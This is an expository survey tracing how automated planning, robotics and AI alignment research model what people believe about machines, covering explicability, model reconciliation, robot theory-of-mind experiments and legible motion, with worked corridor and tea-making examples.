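# How planning, robotics and AI alignment research each came to model what people believe about machines

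## What it means to model a person's beliefs about a machine

People who instruct, supervise or grade a machine rely on their beliefs about what it can do, what it has done and what it is set up to achieve. If those beliefs are wrong, the instruction or grade is wrong too. Since the early 2000s, researchers in automated planning, robotics, machine learning and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want) have worked on this problem. Some built formal theories that represent a person's beliefs about the machine separately from the facts about it.

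Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, give the example of a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest way to comply is to use the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard. The user wants good tea but did not say so, perhaps because they forgot or because it never occurred to them that anyone would use bad leaves. The user does advise the robot to fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea, but does not know that the robot cannot climb ladders.

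The advice is useless as a set of instructions, but it is quite good evidence about the user, provided the robot's software can represent what the user believed when giving it. The user expects the plan to end with a cup of good tea and a ladder standing by the cupboard. Presumably the user cares about the tea and not the ladder, but the plan itself doesn't show this, so Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm has to ask the user.

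The example contains three models. The robot's own model consists of the facts, actions, costs and goals it plans with, and climbing is not among the actions. The person's model of the task covers what the user knows about the kitchen, what they want and what they could do themselves. The person's model of the robot covers the facts, actions, costs and goals that the user believes the robot plans with, and it wrongly includes climbing. If the user had instead described how they would fetch the leaves themselves, the ladder would not be a mistake, and the robot would have to interpret the same plan using the user's beliefs about their own abilities.

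A robot cannot directly observe what a person thinks, so it works with estimates. Kambhampati (2020), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), distinguishes two uses for them. To help someone, a machine must estimate that person's goals and capabilities. To act in ways the person will understand, it must estimate what the person thinks the machine's goals and capabilities are.

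What needs to be modelled also depends on the person's role. *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) describes how a supervisor or teacher relies mainly on their model of the machine, since useful feedback requires some idea of what the machine knows. For an end user, the person's own goals and knowledge matter most, and for a teammate both models matter. Tulli and colleagues also reviewed 46 papers published at four AI conferences between 2020 and 2023. The great majority modelled what the person knows, and there was a clear shortage of work on what the person believes about the machine. This is only a rough indication, because the search relied on keywords and left out robotics venues.

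The same symbol can mean different things in this literature. Kambhampati uses M^H for the person's own model, as do Tulli and colleagues (2024). Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) use it for the person's beliefs about the robot, even though Sreedharan also co-wrote the Tulli paper.

### Mental models and theory of mind

One of the two psychological ideas behind research on people's beliefs about machines is the mental model, a person's working picture of how something behaves, which they use to predict it. Researchers usually trace the idea to the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik. His book *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world in its head and tries out actions on it before risking them in reality, much as an engineer tests a bridge on paper before sending a train over it. Such a model need not look like the thing it represents.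 Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was made of pulleys and levers and looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations in the way that tides do. Craik added that every working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere.

Researchers on computer use later adopted the term "mental model", but there was some confusion about its meaning. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Academies, attributes this to writers who did not make clear who held the model or what it was a model of. Some meant the user's picture of the software, and others meant the researcher's picture of the user's memory. The report uses the term to mean the user's understanding of what a system contains and how and why it works. A user who has only memorised a string of commands lacks this understanding and gets stuck when the task changes, whereas a user with a mental model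 can work out in their head what an untried action would do.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to another agent. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the phrase when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour. In their first experiment, a chimpanzee named Sarah watched short videotapes of a man failing to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that she attributed a purpose to the man, but they granted that the experiment could not rule out simpler explanations, such as that she recognised a familiar sequence of events or picked what she would have done in his place.

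Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the accumulated evidence. They found solid support for the view that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but no evidence at that time that they understand false beliefs. The tea example involves the same distinction. Software that infers "this user wants good tea" has attributed a goal. To explain the ladder, it must also represent the user's belief that the robot can climb, which contradicts the software's own model. A program that assumed the user shared its model, like the chimpanzee who picks what she would have done herself, would treat the ladder as a mistake or be unable to explain it.

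Such a model is also nested, because the robot estimates what a person believes about it. Premack and Woodruff set aside such embedded cases ("Mary knows that John thinks he will win") and remarked that about four levels of embedding make people uncomfortable.

### Plans, rewards and learning from people

Planning researchers describe a kitchen as a list of facts, each true or false, so *n* facts give 2ⁿ possible states. They describe an action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where every goal fact holds, and a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. If the only goal fact is that tea has been made, a plan that uses poor leaves still reaches the goal.

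In real kitchens, actions sometimes fail, and outcomes are better or worse rather than right or wrong. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and the chosen action, and a reward function, which scores outcomes. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the machine got there. Because the machine cannot be sure where an action will lead, it needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, rather than a fixed sequence of steps. The best policy has the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

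A reward function is misspecified when it does not match what the user wants. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for any cup of tea and loses 1 for each action, with no discounting. Making tea from the poor leaves takes the robot four actions and scores 6. Using the good leaves takes seven and scores 3, so the robot serves bad tea. A 5-point bonus for good leaves would raise their score to 8, and the robot would use them instead.

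Much of the alignment literature attributes misspecified objectives to the difficulty of writing reward functions. Mechergui and Sreedharan accept that people write reward functions badly, but they chose to study simple goals, which are far easier to state. They show that a user who misjudges what the robot can do, or reasons badly about what it will do, can still give it a goal that produces unexpected results.

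One approach is to have the machine learn what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which a person's observed behaviour would have been a sensible choice. For example, someone who passes a box of cheap leaves and climbs a ladder to reach better ones probably values the better leaves. Many reward functions fit any single demonstration, including one that scores everything at zero, so the method needs further assumptions, typically that the person chooses well or nearly well given what they want. The person's beliefs also matter. If they included a ladder in the demonstration only because they thought the robot could climb, ignoring that belief may lead to the wrong inference that they value ladders.

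Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses their behaviour. People rate or compare a system's outputs, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and training then adjusts the system's policy to score well with that predictor. Developers commonly train chat assistants this way. The judgements depend on what the raters believe happened, so someone who sees the cup but not the tin will grade the tea they think they got.

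### Four research communities

Human-aware planning is a branch of automated planning, the part of AI that builds programs that choose sequences of actions. Tulli and colleagues trace the steady use of the term "human-aware" to a 2005 paper by Rachid Alami and others on planning for robots that work with people. They trace the link to theory of mind to a 2016 paper by Sandra Devin and Alami. Research on human-aware planning appears at general AI conferences such as AAAI and IJCAI and at ICAPS, the specialist planning conference.

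Human-robot interaction researchers build robots that work around people and test them on human participants. Kambhampati credits social robotics, including work by Brian Scassellati and Cynthia Breazeal in the early 2000s, with taking up these questions long before most of AI did. The field has had its own annual conference since 2006, and Devin and Alami presented their theory-of-mind paper there, so the field and planning research were never fully separate.

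In imitation learning, machines learn skills from demonstrations. The field dates back to the 1980s, and its papers are spread across robotics and machine-learning conferences. One long-standing difficulty, the correspondence problem, is deciding what counts as the same action when teacher and learner have different bodies. It arises, for example, when a user who can climb teaches a robot that cannot.

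AI alignment researchers study how to make a system's behaviour match what people want, including when people state it badly. Norbert Wiener warned about badly stated objectives in 1960, but Mechergui and Sreedharan date the modern form of the problem to 2016, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the assistance game. In this model, a machine helps a person whose reward function it must infer. Alignment researchers publish at machine-learning conferences, and a good deal of their work appears in company reports and on online forums.

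### When a later idea counts as a rediscovery

If two of these communities arrive at the same idea years apart, the later one may have rediscovered it. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such cases were common. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he compared a rediscovered finding to a signal that was lost in the noise of other publications and had to be sent again. He saw some value in the repetition, because an idea that several people find has a better chance of being noticed.

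A later work should be called a rediscovery of an earlier one only if both model the same object, the later work does not cite the earlier one, and there is no sign that its authors drew on it.

Whether two works model the same object is the hardest of these to judge. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Michaël Bikard recalls in INSEAD Knowledge that critics attacked them for being vague about what made two ideas the same. Recent studies rely on later scientists' citations instead. Bikard looks for pairs of papers that other authors habitually cite together in one parenthesis, and he found 10,927 such pairs, according to Clancy in *How common is independent discovery?*. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million articles for papers that independently displaced the same older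 reference. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that the index behind that search is fragile, because one missing citation can move it from one end of its scale to the other.

Bikard's method has a worse problem when fields are separated. It needs later authors who know both papers, and there are few of these when researchers in each field do not read the other's work. That leaves comparing the formal definitions to see whose beliefs each one describes and what those beliefs are about. Experiments can help with this comparison by testing whether a method designed for one definition solves problems posed under the other, but they have no bearing on the remaining tests.

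Dates are easier to compare, though official publication dates can mislead. Kambhampati delivered the AAAI address in February 2018 but published it in the autumn of 2020, and many computer science papers circulate as preprints or workshop papers well before the official version. It is therefore fairer to compare the earliest public versions. A gap of a few months between them suggests simultaneous discovery.

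A missing citation does not show that an author was unaware of a paper or its idea. The author may have known the paper and omitted it for lack of space, or may have learned the idea from a survey that is cited.

Evidence cannot always settle whether researchers borrowed an idea. Merton pointed to diaries, letters and notebooks as sources of facts about multiple discoveries. For recent computer science, the nearest equivalents are acknowledgements, shared co-authors and laboratories, distinctive vocabulary, and what researchers say when asked. Such evidence can show that researchers borrowed an idea, but its absence does not show that they reached it independently. Even an honest denial has limited weight, because people can forget where an idea came from. Merton quotes Sigmund Freud on the "hidden and long-forgotten sources" of ideas that had seemed original to the people who had them.

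The Science Museum Group, in its biographical note on Craik, credits his 1943 book with introducing the concept of the mental model. *What are mental models?*, a page on the psychology of reasoning, gives priority to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as forming a diagram of a state of things and experimenting on it in the mind. The two ideas are similar, but the chapter in which Craik sets out his hypothesis does not mention Peirce. It does credit "Dewey and other pragmatists" with noticing how useful prediction is to a living creature. Peirce founded pragmatism, so Craik may well have got the idea from him indirectly.

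## Planning research and the person's model of the robot

Planning programs work from an explicit description of what a robot can do. This made it fairly easy for planning researchers to write a second description, of what a person believes about the robot, and compare the two.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on this approach, describes a task by its facts, actions, starting state, goal facts and costs. An action's preconditions are the facts it requires, and its effects are the facts it adds or deletes. Performing action *a* in state *s* deletes and adds these facts, giving the new state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs.

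Suppose a robot has to cross a building by one of two corridors. Corridor A takes 3 steps and corridor B takes 5. Rubble blocks A, and clearing it counts as 4 steps. The preconditions of the action "walk A" are that the robot is at the entrance and that A is clear. The action "clear A" adds the fact that A is clear, which is missing from the start state. The optimal plan is to take B, because clearing and walking A would total 7 steps.

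A supervisor outside the building has an old floor plan and doesn't know about the rubble. Human-aware planning represents this with a second planning model, the person's model of the robot. Here it matches the robot's own model except that A is clear at the start, so walking A costs only 3. If the supervisor sees the robot enter B, they will think it has chosen badly, although the planner has made no error.

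### From Toulouse to Arizona

Human-aware planning predates this second model. The term goes back to *Task planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2005), by Alami, Clodic and colleagues at a robotics laboratory in Toulouse. They used "human-aware" for a motion planner that kept the robot at a safe distance from people and preferred paths on which people could easily keep it in sight. For choosing tasks, they gave the robot and the person each a set of actions, with costs that reflected how difficult or pleasant each action was. The robot could then plan for both of them, which let it check that a task was feasible, divide the work and show the person a possible plan.

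Alami and colleagues also wanted plans that made the robot's intentions easy for people to understand. They modelled what the person could do and preferred, but not what the person believed about the robot. Much of this was still a proposal, since Rackham's software did not yet reason about human behaviour.

The same laboratory then built the planners. *Toward Human-Aware Robot Task Planning* (2006) reported initial results. In *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, Montreuil, Clodic and Alami described HATP, the Human Aware Task Planner, which they designed to produce "socially acceptable" plans.

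Sandra Devin and Rachid Alami introduced beliefs into this line of work in a 2016 paper. Their robot estimated what a human partner believed about the plan they were carrying out together, so it could respond when the partner had been away or had not paid attention. Devin's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action*, supervised by Alami and Malik Ghallab, covers the same research. The robot reasoned about beliefs only while executing a plan, so it could react to a misunderstanding but not plan ahead to avoid one. The beliefs were also mainly about the progress of the shared plan, whereas the supervisor in the corridor example is wrong about the model the robot uses to plan.

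Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University became interested in human-robot teams through a project with Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, according to Sreedharan and colleagues. *Coordination in human robot teams using mental modeling*, a paper from that collaboration, describes a robot that turns a teammate's beliefs and intentions into a planning problem and solves it to predict what the teammate will do. The planning problem describes the teammate's own task but not the teammate's view of the robot.

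Two papers changed that in 2017. In one, Yu Zhang, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, and colleagues introduced explicability. In the other, Tathagata Chakraborti and Sarath Sreedharan, then students of Kambhampati, worked with him and Zhang to introduce model reconciliation. Both ideas concern a person's beliefs about the robot. Researchers kept using the older label, "human-aware planning", for all of this work. Tulli and colleagues count a system as human-aware if its designers took interaction with people into account, even if it contains no explicit model of a person, so work with that label may not represent what people believe about the machine.

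### Explicability

Let R stand for the robot's own model and P for the person's model of the robot. (Chakraborti's 2017 paper writes P as M^H, and the 2024 book writes it as M_h^R.) Explicability measures how close a plan π is to the plans that the person expects, given P. If D is a measure of the distance between two plans, the score is

E(π) = −min D(π, π′), where π′ ranges over the plans the person expects.

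An expected plan scores 0, and other plans score lower the further they are from all the expected ones. Sreedharan and colleagues allow any scoring function that behaves this way. The planner looks for the highest-scoring plan that is valid in R. It needs R as well as P because the person may expect the robot to do something it cannot, such as walk straight through rubble.

In their 2017 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a program on people's feedback to predict which task or subgoal people would associate with each step of a plan. They used its predictions in place of an explicit P. Anagha Kulkarni and others in the group later worked with an explicit P and learned the distance measure instead.

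The corridor example shows how much the choice of distance matters. Suppose the supervisor knows that the robot can clear corridors, and at what cost, but sees no need for it to clear one.

| Plan | Cost in the robot's own model | Cost in the person's model | Cost in the person's model after "A is blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk A | Impossible | 3 | Impossible |
| Clear A, then walk it | 7 | 7 | 7 |
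| Walk B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the supervisor is following a dot on a map and notices only which corridor the robot uses, clearing A looks exactly as expected. Its distance from the expected plan is 0, so it is the explicable choice, even though it costs 7 and B costs 5. If the supervisor notices cost instead, B is more explicable as well as cheaper, because it costs 2 more than the expected plan's 3, while clearing A costs 4 more. Designers who want a robot to do what people expect must therefore first find out what people pay attention to.

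### Model reconciliation

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that keeps its best plan and instead corrects the person's model. Earlier planners explained their decisions in terms of their own models, which the paper calls a "soliloquy". Such explanations may help an expert debugging the planner, but they are of little use to someone with a different model of the robot. The 2026 review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* repeats the objection for non-expert users.

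The paper's main example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will see the tucking as a wasted step. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan look right.

Formally, a model reconciliation problem consists of R, P and a plan π* that is optimal in R. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, with infinite cost if the plan fails there, and let C*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns P into a new model P′. Each correction changes one item in P to agree with R, and together they must reduce the gap between the robot's plan and the best plan the person can see:

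C(π*, P′) − C*(P′) < C(π*, P) − C*(P).

A correction can concern a starting fact, a goal, a precondition, an effect or a cost, so the theory covers a person who is mistaken about the robot's goal as well as one who misjudges its abilities. An explanation is complete if it reduces the gap to zero, making π* optimal in P′. In the corridor example, B costs 5 in P and the best plan costs 3, so the gap is 2. After the robot reports that A is blocked, B still costs 5 but no plan costs less, so the explanation is complete.

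Chakraborti and colleagues require the plan to be optimal, not just workable, because psychological research on explanation has found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than something else*. If the plan is optimal in the person's corrected model, the robot can explain why it chose that plan over any alternative the person might have in mind.

The simplest complete explanation lists every difference between R and P, which may be far too much to take in. Listing only the differences that involve the plan's own actions is shorter, but it can miss the one that matters. In the corridor example, the shorter list would be empty because the supervisor is right about B and wrong about a corridor the robot never enters.

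Chakraborti and colleagues therefore search for the smallest complete explanation. The search moves through possible models of the robot, starting from P:

1. Take the model with the fewest corrections so far. At the start this is P itself, with none.
2. Find the cheapest plan in that model and compare its cost with the cost of the robot's plan.
3. If no plan is cheaper than the robot's, stop. The corrections made so far are the explanation.
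4. Otherwise, create new models that each contain one further correction, add them to the queue unless the search has already examined them, and return to the first step.

The search tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones, so when it finds a set that works, no smaller set would have worked. To save time, the program prioritizes corrections that involve actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would currently expect.

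Now suppose the supervisor also wrongly believes that the robot needs a shovel to clear rubble and doesn't have one. In fact it needs no tool. The search first tests P without corrections and finds that walking A, at 3, is better than B. It then tries each correction alone. If the robot says only that it needs no shovel, the supervisor still thinks A is open and prefers it. If it says only that A is blocked, the supervisor concludes that B is the only route left, and the search stops. The robot doesn't need to correct the belief about the shovel, because clearing and walking A would total 7 and the choice of route would stay the same.

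A second mistake sometimes needs correcting too. If the supervisor thought that clearing the rubble took 1 step instead of 4, "A is blocked" would not be enough, because clearing and walking A would seem to take 4 steps, while B takes 5. The robot would also have to say that clearing takes 4 steps. Whether a false belief needs correcting depends on the plan and on the person's other beliefs.

Whether an explanation keeps working can also depend on what the person learns later. Suppose the supervisor falsely believes both that clearing needs a shovel and that it costs 1. "A is blocked" is then a complete explanation, because the supervisor thinks the robot cannot clear anything. If they later learn that clearing needs no shovel, clearing A will seem to cost 4 in total and B will look like a mistake again.

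Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it in this way. To find the smallest one, they start from R and put the person's mistakes back in, looking for the largest set that can remain, in any combination, without undoing the explanation. The explanation then consists of corrections to the person's other mistakes. In this version of the example, the robot would report both the blockage and the true cost of clearing.

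The paper's experiments tested how hard explanations are to compute and involved no human participants. Chakraborti and colleagues created each "person's model" by randomly removing preconditions and effects from the robot's model in three standard planning problems. Where the two models had 10 differences, the smallest complete explanations contained only 1 to 3 corrections. In a delivery problem with 5 differences, they contained 4 or all 5.

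Search time rose steeply with the number of differences. In one problem it rose from 18 seconds for 3 differences to almost two hours for 10. A quicker method replaced the optimality test with simpler checks, but its explanations for two delivery problems must have been incomplete, because each had only 3 corrections and the smallest complete explanation had 5.

### Choosing between the two

A robot can also combine explicability and explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues do this by minimising a weighted sum of the plan's cost, the cost of giving the explanation, and a penalty for anything that still looks wrong to the person afterwards.

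With equal weights and a supervisor who notices only the choice of corridor, clearing A without comment costs 7. Taking B costs 5, plus either the cost of the message if the robot says "A is blocked" or the penalty for surprising the supervisor if it says nothing. The robot should therefore explain if the message costs less than 2 and less than the penalty. If the supervisor judges plans by cost, clearing A is never the best choice, since it costs more than B and also looks worse.

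The cost of a message includes the person's effort to understand it as well as the robot's effort to send it, and it may be high in an emergency. In a search-and-rescue example in the book, a message cost of 50 is enough to make a robot clear a passage instead of explaining a better route. The book also treats messages as actions within the plan, so an ordinary planner can choose what to do and what to say at the same time. Physical actions can then count as messages too, as when someone demonstrates a skill instead of describing it.

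### Assumptions and later work

The 2017 theory assumes that the robot knows P. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn P, but they set that problem aside to concentrate on generating explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable in some settings, such as factories with fixed procedures or rescue teams whose members all start with the same map. They warn that a robot cannot generally learn P by watching people, because people's behaviour reveals their model of their own task rather than of the robot. For example, a supervisor who always walks down corridor B may still expect the robot to take corridor A.

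In 2018, Sreedharan and others introduced a way to relax the assumption by marking parts of P as uncertain. With *k* uncertain items there are 2^*k* possible versions of P, and a safe explanation must work in all of them. The planner needs to check only two: the most permissive version, where every uncertain item makes the task easier, and the least permissive, where every uncertain item makes it harder. A plan that is optimal in the most permissive version and still works in the least permissive one is optimal in every version.

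Safe explanations may tell people things they already know. If the robot isn't sure whether the supervisor knows about the rubble, it can ask before explaining. The group has also trained programs to predict which explanations people will find satisfactory. It has also tried assuming that the person knows fewer facts than the robot.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) drops the explicit P. It describes the assumption of a known P as unrealistic, because people would find it cumbersome to spell out everything they believe. Instead, a language model compares the user's question with the robot's data and predicts where the user and the robot disagree. The system can then explain any such disagreement, even one that doesn't affect whether the plan is optimal. This is probably more practical, but it loses the original method's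 guarantee, because without an explicit P there is no model in which to check that the plan has become optimal.

People's initial picture of a robot may also depend on its appearance. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), participants saw images of three household robots and wrote the explanations they would expect the robots to give. The more human the robot looked, the more often those explanations referred to mental capacities, so a single default version of P is unlikely to suit every robot.

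The theory also assumes that the person will find the best plan in whatever model they have. This is plausible for two corridors, but in a large building someone with a completely accurate map might still miss the best route, and correcting their beliefs would not help. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting people ask about alternatives or showing them a simplified version of the problem, but they say that accurate models of human reasoning are still far off. Tulli and colleagues found that relatively few of the papers they reviewed modelled how people reason, and fewer considered whether people describe the task in the same terms as the machine.

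Even a person who reasons well may struggle with a long explanation. Zhang's group addressed this in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) by dividing an explanation into parts and giving each part when it becomes relevant. One version explains just enough to make the plan so far match what the person expects, and another explains only the next action. For simplicity, the group left out differences in starting facts and goals, so their formulation could not represent the rubble in corridor A.

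Machines may also be unable to find optimal plans. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies model reconciliation to systems that combine discrete choices with continuous quantities. Finding an optimal plan for such systems is undecidable, which means no program can do it in every case. The work also questions whether explanations need optimal plans. A weaker standard would make the method more widely usable, but the robot could no longer guarantee that the person will find no better alternative.

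The Toulouse researchers have moved reasoning about beliefs from execution into planning. If a robot salts the cooking water while its partner is out of the room, the partner cannot see the salt on returning and may add more. The planner in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2023) predicts such differences in belief and determines whether and when the robot should say something. *Reasoning on Human Beliefs and Decisions and Integrating their Anticipation* (2026) continues this approach and adds corrective actions to the plan. LAAS-CNRS, the Toulouse laboratory, also lists a paper by Gabriele Sartor and Alami on a planner that takes agents' expectations into account, presented in June 2026 at an ICAPS workshop on human-aware and explainable planning.

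The 2017 theory also assumes that the robot's model is correct. Every correction moves P towards R, so if the supervisor knows that the rubble was cleared this morning but the robot's map still shows it, the method will change the supervisor's accurate belief to match the outdated map. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could dispute an explanation and get the robot to update its own model, but their algorithms only change the person's model.

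## Robotics research on readable motion and learning by imitation

Planning researchers could write out a person's beliefs about a robot as a second set of facts, actions and costs. Roboticists whose machines shared a room with people rarely had such a list, but they had sensor data on where people stood, looked and reached, and they could choose how the robot moved. Their first models of belief therefore covered what a person could see. They modeled beliefs about the robot itself later, in work on motion that reveals the robot's goal and on people who misjudge its controls.

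### Theory of mind for robots

Some of the earliest work tried to build theory of mind into a robot in the order children acquire it. Scassellati's *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* compared two psychological accounts of that order. Alan Leslie's account has three mechanisms, which deal with objects that obey mechanics, agents that pursue goals, and beliefs. The third develops between about 18 months and four years of age. Simon Baron-Cohen's account starts with detectors for self-propelled movement and for eyes, which feed a mechanism for sharing attention with someone else. Experience with shared attention eventually enables the child to represent beliefs, including ones the child knows to be false.

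Scassellati wanted a robot that could learn from untrained people through ordinary social signals. The robot might also help psychologists, who could vary its "development" in ways that nobody could try on a child. When Scassellati presented the work in 2000, the robot, an upper torso at MIT named Cog, still had only basic social skills. It could find faces and eyes, but it could not attribute beliefs to anyone. A system for telling animate from inanimate motion was in progress, and it still classified a tree moving in the wind as animate.

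A group at the US Naval Research Laboratory began with a narrower skill, working out what a scene looks like from where someone else is. Trafton, Cassimatis and colleagues (2005), in *Enabling effective human-robot interaction using perspective-taking in robots*, studied astronauts training together in a NASA water tank to assemble part of the space station, then built the skill into a robot. Schultz (2007), in *Using Computational Cognitive Models to Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, reports that recordings of the astronauts contained about 4,000 utterances and that the speakers changed their frame of reference roughly every other utterance. About a quarter of the time, they had to adopt someone else's viewpoint or make the other person adopt theirs.

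Schultz, who worked on both projects, gives the example of an astronaut who says "Pass me the wrench" to a robot that can see two wrenches, one of which is hidden from the astronaut. A human helper would probably pass the wrench they can both see. The laboratory's robot could solve problems like this by simulating the scene from the astronaut's position, where only one wrench is visible and the request is clear. In *Perspective-Taking With Robots* (2005), people who gave a robot an ambiguous request preferred that it either ask for clarification or take their perspective and act on it.

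The wrench problem depends only on what the astronaut can see now. People also remember where objects were, and those objects may have moved. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes software that deals with this for Leonardo, a humanoid robot at the MIT Media Laboratory. The software keeps two sets of records about the objects in the room, one for the robot and one for the person. Every sensor reading updates the robot's set. For the person's set, the software first recalculates each reading from the person's position and discards anything outside their field of view or behind an obstacle. It then runs the remaining readings through a second copy of the robot's tracking program. That copy has a memory, so if someone moves an object while the person is out of the room, the person's records still show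 it where they last saw it.

Breazeal and colleagues tested the robot Leonardo with a version of a classic test of whether children understand false beliefs. A person sees an experimenter lock cookies in box A and chips in box B, and then leaves. The experimenter swaps the snacks, and the person comes back and tries to open box A. Leonardo's software matches the person's action to one in the robot's own repertoire, then uses its records of what the person believes to infer that the person wants the cookies. It plans for the same goal using the robot's own records, so Leonardo can open box B or hand over cookies from its own supply. A program with a single set of records would conclude that the person wanted chips, because box A now holds them.

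People also find this takes effort. When 20 participants played the helper, 14 handed over the right snack after a swap and 3 handed over the wrong one. Without a swap, the numbers were 16 and 2, so the false belief accounted for only a few of the failures. Several participants said they had trouble remembering where everything was.

The two sets of records also help when the person is a teacher. Suppose a screen hides one of four buttons from the teacher, who presses the other three. According to the robot's records, the lesson is to press those three and leave the fourth alone, but according to the teacher's, it is to press every button. Breazeal and colleagues run the learning program on both sets and keep the lesson from the teacher's records when the two conflict. *Perspective Taking*, an earlier paper on this design, compared the design's performance with data from human learners.

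These models do represent false beliefs, but the beliefs are about snacks and buttons, not about Leonardo. The person who told a household robot to climb a ladder was wrong about which actions the robot could perform. Leonardo's software could not represent that mistake because it interprets people's actions by matching them to the robot's own repertoire, so it cannot interpret an action the robot lacks. Suitable notation was available. Breazeal and colleagues point out that their action descriptions, which include preconditions and an expected result, resemble those of classical planning. The researchers could in principle have kept a second repertoire for what the person thought Leonardo could do.

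### Shared mental models

Another line of work came from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and each other. In the early 1990s, Sharolyn Converse, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas proposed that members of a good team hold similar mental models of their task and of one another, so they can anticipate each other's needs. *The importance of shared mental models and shared situation awareness* applied the idea to military-style ground robots, which people mostly drove by remote control. To become teammates, the robots would have to help create and maintain a shared understanding of the situation.

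*Human-Robot Interactive Planning Using Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2012) borrowed a training method from human teams, in which members swap jobs to learn what the others need. In a virtual task, the person and the robot switched roles so the person could show how they wanted the robot's part done. Participants who trained this way agreed more strongly that the robot had performed according to their preferences than those who used standard interactive reinforcement learning. A later version, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), also proposed using the convergence of the "robot mental model" to detect human errors during the task.

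The mental model that Nikolaidis and colleagues measured is the robot's rather than the person's, a distinction that is again easy to confuse, and it describes how to do the shared task. It could match the person's preferences exactly even if the person were badly mistaken about what the robot could do. Swapping roles may well correct some of those mistakes, because the person tries the robot's job, but the robot does not model the mistakes. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues later turned the behavioural research into a computational framework for robots. One of those colleagues, the Tufts researcher Matthias Scheutz, had worked with Kambhampati's planning group, so ideas about mental models had at least one route between planning and robotics.

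### Legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) modelled what people believe about which goal a robot is pursuing. In their typical case, a person watches a robot reach for one of two objects on a table. They defined the robot's motion as predictable if it matches what the observer would expect given the goal, and as legible if it lets the observer infer the goal quickly and confidently.

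The term "legible" comes from handwriting. People write legibly when they want someone else to read the result, and this takes some effort. In a diary they fall back on their usual scrawl. That scrawl is predictable, because a friend who opened the diary would expect it, but it may be quite hard to read.

Earlier roboticists, including Alami's group in Toulouse, tended to assume that a robot that moved as expected would make its intentions clear. This assumption holds if there is only one object to reach for. If two objects are close together, an observer would expect a direct reach toward either one, and for much of the movement cannot tell which one the robot is reaching for.

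The observer's inference has a formula. Let S be the starting point, Q the robot's present position, ξ the path it has taken from S to Q, and G one of the possible goals. C(ξ) is the cost of the path so far, as the observer reckons it, and V_G(x) is the lowest possible cost of getting from x to G. The probability that the observer gives to G is then

P(G | ξ) = (1/Z) · [exp(−C(ξ) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] · P(G).

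P(G) is the probability of goal G before the robot moves, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The formula appears in this form in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), which combines the 2013 paper with work on generating such motion.

To derive the formula, Dragan and Srinivasa begin with Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of seeing this path if the robot were heading for G. They take that to be the share of all routes to G that begin with this path, giving inefficient routes exponentially less weight than efficient ones. Adding up every possible route is impractical, so they approximate each total using only the most efficient route. The fraction in the formula therefore compares the most efficient route to G that includes the path so far with the most efficient route to G from the start. The more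 of a detour the path would be on the way to a goal, the less probable that goal becomes.

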